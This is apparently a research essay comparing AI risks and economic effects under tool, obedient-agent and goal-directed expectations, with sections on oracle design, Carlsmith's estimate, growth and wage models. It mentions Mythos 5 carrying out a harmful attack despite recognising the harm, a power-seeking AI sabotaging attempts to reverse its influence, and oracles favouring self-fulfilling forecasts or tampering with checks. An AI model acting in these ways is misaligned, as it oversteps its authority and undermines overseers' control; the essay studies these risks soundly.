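In Russell's best-known example of a harmful request, which Thorstad quotes, someone asks a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test millions of drugs. The system has no goal beyond the request, but it ignores limits that nobody thought to state.

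Thorstad replies that a system clever enough to do this would understand the request better. He gave the same goal to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, and asked whether it would give people tumours. It refused, and said its aim would be to save lives. Many real cases of misread goals come from much simpler systems. One agent was rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

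This counters the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to know what people mean, but a sensible reply in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will behave during a long task. In the replays of its attack on a software project, Mythos 5 could say that the attack would harm a real person and still carry it out. Obedient systems are less likely to give everyone tumours than to overstep as Mythos 5 did, by taking some smaller unauthorised action to get the job done.

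People can usually stop such an accident by changing the request. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a similar comparison with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. An AI with its own reasons to continue would work against the clean-up. An answer-only oracle is safer still, because somebody has to carry out its plan. Nobody would carry out the tumour plan, but people might follow a plan whose flaw they couldn't see.

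### Misuse and concentrated power

Misuse requires a capable system and a person with a harmful aim. A system whose only goal is to carry out requests is especially easy to misuse, because it would not refuse any of them. An AI with goals of its own could be safer against misuse if those goals included a firm refusal to help with murder. Developers can build some refusals into an obedient system too, but then it no longer does whatever its user asks.

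An oracle that only answers questions could tell a poisoner what to make, but the poisoner would still have to buy the ingredients, mix them and avoid getting caught. A system that can act could do much of that work. The Scientist AI design doesn't remove this danger, since its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

The most powerful misuser of AI could be a government or the head of a company. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all 50 comply is only 0.5% (0.9^50). If obedient AI systems take over 45 of the jobs, the order needs just five people, and the chance that they all comply is 59% (0.9^5). Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but replacing officials with obedient AI removes people who could refuse. An answer-only oracle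 would leave all 50 officials in place, though it might help the ruler decide which of them to dismiss first.

Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the danger that AI will take over, but increases the danger that whoever commands it will. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith treats AI-powered authoritarianism as a separate threat from AI escaping control. He supports worldwide limits on developing superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, but notes that such limits could make extreme concentrations of power more likely.

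### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without anyone taking it from them. A town council might ask an AI for a budget every year and change less of it each time, because the AI's budgets are better than the staff's. After ten years the council still votes, but nobody in the town hall can write a budget or recognise a bad one. This could happen with any of the systems people expect, including a pure oracle, as long as its advice is good enough that people stop checking it.

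Some AI researchers think this kind of harm gets too little attention. One respondent to the survey in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI. The respondent thought the real danger was slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality.

For years, people's gradual loss of influence could look the same as a patient takeover by AI. Carlsmith points out that an AI seeking power might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. The difference would appear when people tried to reverse course. If the town decided to train its own budget staff again, an obedient system would help, while one that wanted to keep its influence might advise against it or train the staff badly.

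### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A pure oracle can cause harm even if nobody misuses it. If training rewarded answers for their effect on readers, the oracle might soothe or flatter them, as the adviser flattered the health ministers. An oracle trained only to be accurate may instead favour self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the company profits example.

Suppose newspapers publish an oracle's monthly forecast of the chance that a certain bank will fail. If the forecast is below 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If the forecast is 10% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be exactly right.

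Now suppose training penalises the oracle by the square of its error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. A forecast of 5% has an average penalty of

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475,

while a forecast of 99% has an average penalty of

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099.

The oracle scores better by announcing the collapse, even if it has no goal of harming the bank, because a panic is easier to predict than an ordinary month. This is the exception that the LessWrong commenter allowed for but thought unlikely. It can arise here because depositors read the forecast before the oracle is scored.

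The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke designed removes this incentive, because it earns a reward only for forecasts that nobody reads. A hidden forecast can't start a panic, so the oracle does better by answering 5%, the chance of failure when nobody has seen a forecast, than by answering 99%.

The oracle now has no motive to start a run, but it could still start one by accident. If the bank got into trouble and its chance of failure without a forecast rose to 30%, the oracle would answer 30%, and publishing that answer would cause a run. If a central bank read the answer in private instead, it could lend the bank enough to survive.

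The method has other limits:

- The oracle must have no way of tampering with the automatic check of its hidden answers.
- The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If it makes monthly forecasts for 1,000 banks and its designers hide one in 100, it gets ten scores a month. At a failure rate of 5%, those include one failure every two months.
- When an answer is hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. In the case of the troubled bank, the second oracle's published 30% would start a run, so the first oracle's best forecast would become 99%.

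*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the oracle plans using a model of the world where its answers stay hidden. In reality, people could read every answer, but the answers would be only as good as that model.

Restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no", as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth design, wouldn't protect the bank, because a published "yes" is enough to cause a panic. They say the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They also warn against splitting a longer answer between oracles whose work nobody can check separately. Two oracles that each choose from 32 safe messages can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may not be safe.

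### The hazards under each expectation

In the table, the answer-only version of the long-horizon oracle belongs with the tool, because both leave the doing to people.

| Hazard | Tool or answer-only oracle | Acts, but has no goals beyond the request | Has goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI | Very unlikely unless someone builds an agent around it | Unlikely unless the request is open-ended | Possible if the goals are lasting and wide in scope |
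| Request taken too far | Only if people carry out a bad plan | The most typical accident | Possible, and harder to correct |
| Misuse | Provides knowledge, while people do the work | Provides knowledge and labour | Depends on what its goals lead it to refuse |
| Concentration of power | Limited, since rulers still need helpers | Greatest danger | Rulers may find it unreliable, or lose power to it |
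| Gradual loss of influence | Possible if people stop checking its advice | Possible, and probably faster | Possible, and perhaps deliberate |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Possible if training scores forecasts that people have read | Same | Same, and forecasts may also serve its goals |

Someone who stops expecting AI to have its own goals and starts expecting obedient agents should think AI takeover less likely and concentration of power more likely. Their estimate of the total risk could rise or fall.

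### One premise in Carlsmith's estimate

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of six premises about events by 2070, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. The two right-hand columns recalculate his result for people with different expectations, to show how much the assumption changes it.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | AI mostly stays a tool | Obedient agents are easy to build |
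|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build very capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
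| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The two lower estimates are equal, but they depend on different evidence. Carlsmith doubted the premise of strong incentives mainly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, perhaps because collections of specialised systems do most tasks, as Drexler proposed. Millions of people signed up for agents in 2026, which makes 20% hard to defend for that premise. Those sign-ups aren't evidence against the 10%, because a long-horizon oracle that acts also makes plans and carries them out. Tests of what agents do after someone cancels a task would provide direct evidence about the 10%.

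Lowering the incentives premise also reduces the risk by less than the table suggests. Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound, since someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. If that addition stays the same, the estimate falls from 6–7% to 2–3%, a drop of a little over half instead of three quarters. None of these figures cover AI that puts the wrong people in power.

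In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the product would have been only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about at least one of the others. His estimate was already uncertain in 2021, when trying low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

In late 2025 Carlsmith wrote that companies such as Anthropic are building technology with a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date or list of premises, so this isn't necessarily a further increase in his estimate.

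### What AI researchers expect

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", while 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Respondents who expected AIs to be tools were more likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

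Expecting AI to be a tool is a good reason to worry less about takeover, but not to worry less about misuse or a gradual loss of influence. Some respondents apparently made this distinction. The earlier statement had 37% agreement, and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both, at least 14% agreed with both statements (37 + 77 − 100).

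The response rate was only 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about eight to ten people, so one or two different answers could noticeably change their averages.

The survey also can't show which belief comes first. Expecting tools may make people less worried, or people who dislike predictions of doom may find the idea of tools attractive. Field suspects that unfamiliarity with safety research explains much of the scepticism. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 29% of them expected tools, compared with 41% of the rest. But that 29% is only about seven people, and those who already worry about AI are more likely to read about instrumental convergence.

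Field also gave each respondent one of four passages at random, including a warning by Russell and an ordinary news article about AI misuse. This could have shown whether an argument for concern changes beliefs, but opinions barely changed after any passage.

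## Growth forecasts for AI that assists and AI that works alone

An AI system's own goals matter a great deal to forecasts of takeover, but they hardly appear in forecasts of economic growth, which depend more on whether a person has to take part in each piece of work. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, makes the most direct comparison. It models two extreme futures, a Tool World where AI only assists people and an Agent World where it can replace them. Sytsma presents these as limits on what could happen, not as predictions.

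### Two formulas for output

Both worlds start in 2025 with the same population, machines and technology. In Tool World, yearly output is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α),

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. The exponent α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. AI has no term of its own here. It helps researchers find new ideas, the ideas raise A, and a higher A makes every worker more productive.

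In Agent World, AI systems are workers too:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α).

N is the number of AI workers, and ω is the number of people each one can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10.

To see how much the extra term can raise output, suppose the capital share is one third and machines and technology stay fixed. If the economy gains one AI worker per person, each as productive as a person, labour doubles and output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. Output less than doubles because twice as many workers share the same machines. If each AI worker is ten times as productive as a person, labour rises elevenfold and output rises by a factor of 11^(2/3), or about 4.9. Technology in Tool World would have to improve elevenfold to produce the same increase with the same machines and people. At 1.1% a year, the average rate in Sytsma's model without AI, that would take about 220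 years.

The number of AI workers is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = χC,

where χ is the number of workers that one unit of hardware can run. Firms add to C by investing part of the economy's output in it. Sytsma assumes that the price of computing falls by 15% a year, so a given sum buys about 26 times as much hardware in 2045 as in 2025. From some year between 2026 and 2030, χ also starts to rise as hardware gets cheaper, which is how the model represents AI that helps to make more AI.

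Technology improves faster when more researchers work on it, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. In Tool World, AI makes a human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each AI researcher is as productive as 1 to 20 humans.

### Results of 1,000 runs

Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's AI inputs, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. The results cover 2025 to 2045. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the total output of the economy.

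| World | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's on average, and the median difference is 2.6 points. In 2045 it is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. Sytsma variously rounds this to 3.6, "three times" and "nearly four times".

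Compounding the average difference in growth doesn't produce any of these ratios, since 1.038^20 is only about 2.1. The median difference compounds to about 1.7. The higher average must come from a minority of very fast runs. If Agent World grew 2.6 points faster in nine of ten runs and 14.6 points faster in the tenth, the average difference would be 3.8 points. But Agent World would end up 1.7 times as large in nine runs and 15 times as large in the tenth, for an average of 3.0. Sytsma reports that in some runs Agent World's economy was several orders of magnitude larger. One run in 1,000 with a ratio of 1,000 would raise the average ratio by about 1. A ratio of 1.7 is a better guide than 3.6 to what usually happens in the model.

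Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, AI workers are inefficient and short of computing power. A few inefficient agents can be worse than none, probably because only Tool World's research formula includes the productivity human researchers gain from AI assistants.

The best predictors of the difference in growth are χ and the share of GDP that goes into computing hardware. Both are very uncertain. Sytsma lets χ vary by a factor of 1,000 and the hardware share range from 0.3% to 10%. Each AI worker's productivity at ordinary work matters much less.

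Sytsma also finds an apparent threshold. Agent World economies gain little when AI makes up less than a quarter of researchers, but when it makes up 90% or more, they are growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. This is doubtful because AI dominates research in exactly the runs where AI workers are cheap and plentiful, which would speed up growth anyway. A country with expensive agents couldn't get the same growth by dismissing human researchers to raise AI's share.

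### Assumptions that favour agents

Tool World grows slowly because Sytsma defines it so that AI can't add to the number of workers. That number follows a projection of the American population, which grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045. Sytsma therefore calls the advantage of Agent World "unsurprising". The model can estimate how large the advantage would be if AI systems became workers, but it isn't independent evidence that they will.

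The limit on tools is also fairly strict. The best research assistant in Tool World makes a person 1.9 times as productive. If a tool did 90% of a researcher's work, leaving only the choice of questions and the final check, the researcher could do ten times as much. Some of the gap between the two worlds therefore comes from comparing modest tools with very good agents.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds AI workers to human ones, as though either could do any job. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of present AI suggest the two complement each other, and that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if this continued. A footnote suggests that the wide range for AI productivity already allows for activities that resist automation, but a low ω only means that replacing a person takes more AI workers, so with enough hardware AI can still replace everyone in the model.

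Finally, the model assumes that AI does what people want and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political backlash. Its results for Agent World therefore include all the benefits of autonomy but no accidents. To partly make up for this, Sytsma calculates how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth for a planner to choose it. The answer is between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP if output is counted only up to 2045 and discounted by 8% a year. It is lower for more cautious planners.

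These amounts are small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. The least cautious planner in Sytsma's calculation values output in proportion to its square root, and would choose Agent World unless Tool World's output were 23% higher. For that planner, a 10% chance that Agent World loses all its output from the start would cancel Agent World's advantage, since 0.9² and 1/1.23 are both about 0.81. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI, more than 10% by 2070, is similar, although some of the catastrophes it covers would happen after Sytsma's calculation ends.

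Sytsma also estimates that, in the median run, starting AI self-replication a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. This overstates the value of the earlier start, because the method moves the whole growth path forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same formula would give about 20% for an economy that grew by a steady 2% with no self-replication.

### Autonomy without desire

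The model includes a term for AI that works alone but none for the AI's goals. N depends on how much firms invest, what hardware costs and how efficiently the software runs, while ω depends on how much work each system completes. Sytsma uses "self-replication" to mean that firms deploy more agents as agents become cheaper to run, not that the AI wants to spread.

A long-horizon oracle that acts on request therefore fits Agent World. It can do a whole job, from the first instruction to the finished product, and if it has no goals beyond the request, it also largely satisfies the assumption that AI stays aligned with what people want. Expecting AI never to have goals of its own is not a reason to forecast slow growth.

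This forecast depends mostly on the "long tasks" part of the hypothesis. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. If an AI system can handle only one-hour tasks, replacing that person takes about 2,000 requests a year, and somebody has to write each request and check the result. If it can handle month-long tasks, 12 requests are enough. As the tasks get longer, people do less of the work and Tool World gradually turns into Agent World, regardless of the system's goals.

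An oracle that only answers questions falls between the two worlds. It can't file a tax application or run a factory, so it adds little to N in those jobs. In mathematics or engineering design, however, finding the answer can be most of the work, so the oracle could still do the job of many researchers. Tests and experiments would slow it down wherever people had to carry them out.

Goals can still affect growth indirectly, through trust. If firms feared that their AI workers had aims of their own, they might insist on supervision. If supervising one AI worker takes a tenth of a person's time, each person can supervise at most ten. If each AI worker is also as productive as a person, and everybody became a supervisor, labour would rise tenfold and output, with machines and technology fixed, would rise by a factor of about 4.6. The economy would then be much richer than Tool World, but its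 growth would again be limited by population, because the number of AI workers could grow only as fast as the number of people.

### From almost nothing to explosive growth

The best-known low forecast, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each (*The simple macroeconomics of AI*, 2025). Acemoglu expects AI to have a meaningful effect on only about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years, and takes the average gain from AI tools to be about 14% (Fortune, 2024). Multiplying these gives a rise of roughly 0.65% over the whole decade in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). Acemoglu's own figure is 0.66%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP, including the effects of extra investment, as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

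That is between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year, close to the 0.2 points that AI adds in Tool World. Acemoglu's result depends heavily on the two inputs, which come from evidence available by 2024, before companies sold general agents that work for hours. If AI affected 40% of tasks and saved half the cost of each, the same multiplication would give 20%. The method is also meant for fairly small changes and doesn't include AI that speeds up research, so it can't rule out the results of Sytsma's fastest runs.

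The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can build AI workers but not people. In Tool World, with a capital share of one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, because the number of workers stays the same. In Agent World, once AI does nearly all the work, doubling both the machines and the computing hardware doubles output. The larger output pays for more of both, which raises output again by the same proportion, so growth no longer slows as capital accumulates. If AI workers also improve technology, or the hardware gets cheaper, each round of investment is more productive than the last and growth speeds up.

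The usual objection is that some tasks will be hard to automate. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI can do nine of them instantly and at no cost. The last hour still needs a person, so output per person can rise at most tenfold, however many AI workers there are. That hour might be a court hearing, a nurse's visit or a legally required signature. Sytsma cites Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), who found that AI could sharply increase innovation but that growth might still be capped if some stages need human input. Sytsma also cites Nordhaus (2021), who thought unbounded growth was possible in the long run but not imminent.

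This is a strong objection to unlimited growth but a weaker one to several decades of very fast growth. If the human part of the work fell from 10% to 1% over 20 years, the ceiling on output per person would rise from 10 to 100 times the original level, allowing growth of about 12% a year. A forecaster needs to know how quickly the remaining human tasks shrink, and some will shrink slowly because people want to keep them. For example, a law that required a named person to approve every large payment would hold growth back even if AI could judge the payments better.

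### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is a good place to look for early signs of Agent World, since most of the work happens on computers and the companies that do it have the best models. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its results in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

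The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier results were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

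METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

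Anthropic's own measure of activity had risen much more. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, explains that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If code counted for half of research, as labour counts for two thirds of output in the example above, eight times the code would give 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

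Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported in October no significant speed-up in its progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

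Both statements can be true. If ideas get harder to find, as Sytsma's model assumes, a lab needs more research effort each year just to keep its pace, and AI could be supplying the extra effort. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, so DeepMind's October report still counts against the idea that AI is speeding up progress at every leading lab.

Even a doubling at Anthropic is weak evidence about the rest of the economy. A lab can score a new model within hours, while most firms have to wait for a regulator or a customer. The systems at Anthropic sped up research under human direction, which supports the view that AI can accelerate research without goals of its own. However, they were not fully independent researchers like those in Agent World.

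### The American economy so far

The clearest economic effect of AI up to late 2026 comes from building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but this had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that three quarters of the spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American output, leaving a quarter of the 1.3% to raise GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment adds less to GDP growth once they subtract imports.

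The boom in share prices has made people richer and more willing to spend. Together with the data centres, it has raised GDP by about 0.6%. This is an increase in the size of the economy, not in its yearly growth rate, and it excludes any gain in productivity. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

Other economists have found little effect of AI on productivity. Federal Reserve staff, in work mostly completed in June, thought the effect was small so far and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had older causes (Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by just 0.07% in the year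 to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

Furman is more hopeful about the future. In July he told a Chinese reporter that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to labour productivity since 2019, and that yearly productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. He didn't expect the 10% a year that some in Silicon Valley hope for (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). If his rough figure for the past is right, the gain so far is not far below what Acemoglu expected over ten years, although the two measure productivity differently.

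Weak productivity figures in 2026 are only slight evidence against Agent World, because in most of Sytsma's runs its economy takes 10 to 15 years to pull ahead. Even in the runs where AI makes up at least 90% of researchers, technology between about 2037 and 2040 improves more slowly than it did at the start, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research workforce.

Investment is more informative this early, since it is one of the two numbers that matter most in the model. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Sytsma's range for computing investment started at 0.3%, based on worldwide spending on cloud services in late 2024. The two measures cover different things, but the United States is clearly well above the bottom of the range. That money will produce Agent World's growth only if the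 hardware runs systems that can finish jobs on their own, and most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

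## Wages, firms and AI as an economic actor

An economy that grows quickly because of AI could still pay many people less than before. Who gains depends partly on whether AI can only advise people or can also do their work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a model to compare the two cases.

### Workers, solvers and AI agents

People in the model differ only in what they know. Someone with knowledge z, a number between 0 and 1, can solve a fraction z of the problems that come up at work. Each person has one unit of time to spend on a job, which produces one unit of output if somebody solves its problem and nothing otherwise. A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver, a more knowledgeable person whose only job is to help. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer either. One solver can therefore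 support

n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. Workers who know more ask less often, so a solver can support more of them. In the baseline case, the less knowledgeable people become workers and the rest become solvers.

AI then adds a large number of identical agents, all with knowledge z_AI. Each agent runs on one unit of compute, which firms rent from its owners. Autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver, while advice-only AI can only be a solver, much like an oracle.

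Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more AI agents than people have time to work with. If AI is autonomous, the spare agents work alone and produce z_AI each, so no owner will rent out an agent for less than that. If AI can only advise, the spare agents sit idle, and competition between their owners pushes the rent to zero.

### A trainee, an accountant and a partner

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with h = 0.5, knowledge spread evenly across the population, and an advanced AI that can solve 85% of problems. Solving the equations with these values gives the following wages for three people, in units of output.

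| Person | Problems solved alone | Wage without AI | Wage with advice-only AI | Wage with autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 20% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Accountant | 85% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Partner | 100% | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

The trainee gets stuck on 80% of problems, so one AI solver can support 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 trainees. Together they produce 2.5 × 0.85 = 2.125. Autonomous AI costs 0.85 to rent, which leaves 1.275, or 0.51 for each trainee. Advice-only AI costs nothing, so each trainee keeps the full 0.85.

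The partner gains from autonomous AI by supervising it. An AI worker gets stuck on 15% of problems, so the partner can support 1 / (0.5 × 0.15) = 13.3 of them. Each produces 1 with the partner's help and costs 0.85, so the partner keeps 13.3 × 0.15 = 2.00. With advice-only AI, the partner can supervise only people, who now expect at least 0.85 because they can get good advice for free.

The accountant loses whether AI is autonomous or only gives advice. Autonomous AI can do everything the accountant can, so nobody will pay the accountant more than it costs to rent an AI agent. Advice-only AI takes away the extra income the accountant used to earn by helping trainees, though it doesn't compete for the accountant's own work.

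In this example, total wages rise by about 3% with autonomous AI and by 26% with advice-only AI. Output is higher with autonomous AI, because no autonomous agent sits idle. With three AI agents per person, output per person is about 3.26 if the agents are autonomous and 0.87 if they can only advise, but 2.55 of the 3.26 goes to the owners of compute as rent.

Ide and Talamàs prove that their main comparisons hold however knowledge is distributed among people. Output is higher with autonomous AI than with advice-only AI. The least knowledgeable people do at least as well with advice-only AI as with autonomous AI or no AI, while the most knowledgeable do at least as well with autonomous AI as with advice-only AI. A government that banned autonomous AI would therefore reduce both wage inequality and output.

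### Basic and superintelligent AI

The trainee gains from autonomous AI only if it is good enough. Suppose it can solve 42.5% of problems, which makes it "basic" in the model because people with that much knowledge were workers before AI. The best solvers leave to supervise AI workers, and people who used to be workers replace them as solvers. The trainee's new helper can solve only 62% of problems, compared with 85% for the previous one, so the trainee's wage falls from 0.45 to 0.33. Basic AI that can only advise does much less harm, and firms don't use it if it can solve less than about 36% of problems.

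The partner earns 2.00 whether autonomous AI can solve 42.5%, 85% or 99% of problems. At 99%, the partner adds only 0.01 to each agent's output but can supervise 200 agents. The partner's wage falls to 1.00, well below the 1.58 earned before AI, only when AI can solve every problem without the partner. A real partner probably could not keep up with 200 agents, so actual wages at the top might start to fall earlier. The gain at the top also depends on each request for help taking fairly little of the solver's time. If requests take a lot of time, AI can sometimes harm the most knowledgeable people too.

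The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects intellectuals to face something like the superintelligent case. He argues that AI is already better than they are at knowing things, so the next generation will earn less from being well read. He recommends charisma and meeting people face to face, and says he has made about two and a half times as many personal appearances since GPT-4 came out.

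### When jobs run out

Everyone in these examples has a job because of the model's assumption that there is more work than people and AI agents can do. Ide and Talamàs find that if autonomous agents outnumber the available tasks, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks whether firms would create new tasks fast enough to prevent this. Turning a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt has a cost, because somebody has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and accept liability. If the cost is 0.25 and the AI solves 85% of problems, each new task nets 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. Firms keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare compute, and people's time keeps its value. If the cost is 0.90, new tasks lose money, and the AI takes over existing ones. With advice-only AI, every task still needs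 a person, so nobody becomes unemployed however much compute there is.

Radiology is Garicano's example of how long people can stay necessary. By 2017 AI models could beat radiologists on some tests of reading scans, yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. Hospitals still needed a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility.

The model may also explain why studies of AI at work seem to contradict each other. In one study that Ide and Talamàs cite, an AI assistant made less skilled staff at a customer-support centre much more productive but hardly helped experienced staff. Another found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers advertised fewer low-level office jobs and more executive ones. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the first study measured the effect of AI as an adviser and that the second reflects employers treating AI as a basic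 co-worker. This is plausible, but ChatGPT could only answer questions in 2022. Employers may have been anticipating agents, or they may have cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

The model treats people's knowledge as fixed, but accountants learn their profession by doing trainee work. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this kind of learning and finds that competing firms automate early-career tasks more than is good for society. If so, autonomous AI could eventually leave firms short of partners to supervise it.

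### A ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work without human help, given enough compute. People may keep their jobs in this economy, but nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. The long-run wage for a skill is at most

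W = A × CEU,

where A is how much output one unit of compute produces and CEU is the number of units needed to replace a person with that skill. The accountant's wage of 0.85 is a simple case, since one unit of compute replaces the accountant and produces 0.85.

Restrepo separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, from work that doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow, such as crafts or hospitality. AI eventually takes part in all the essential work. It might leave some of the other work entirely to people, but only because so many people are available to do it that their wages stay below the ceiling.

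Labour's share of income can be no larger than people's share of the economy's computing power, counting human work as the compute needed to replace it. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Taking 10¹⁷ for each of eight billion people gives a human total of 8 × 10²⁶, so the limit is now close to 100%. If computers matched the human total, labour could get at most half of all income, and if they reached a hundred times that total, at most about 1%. Matching it would take an 800,000-fold increase, or about six years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues described. Both the size of the increase and the time it would take are very uncertain.

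Restrepo also argues that AI cannot reduce total wages. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before AI arrived. In a competitive economy, they must already earn at least the value of that output, because otherwise moving them there would increase total output. But besides their skills, the workers would need land and energy, and data centres might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case, although he thinks AI would also help expand the supply of such resources.

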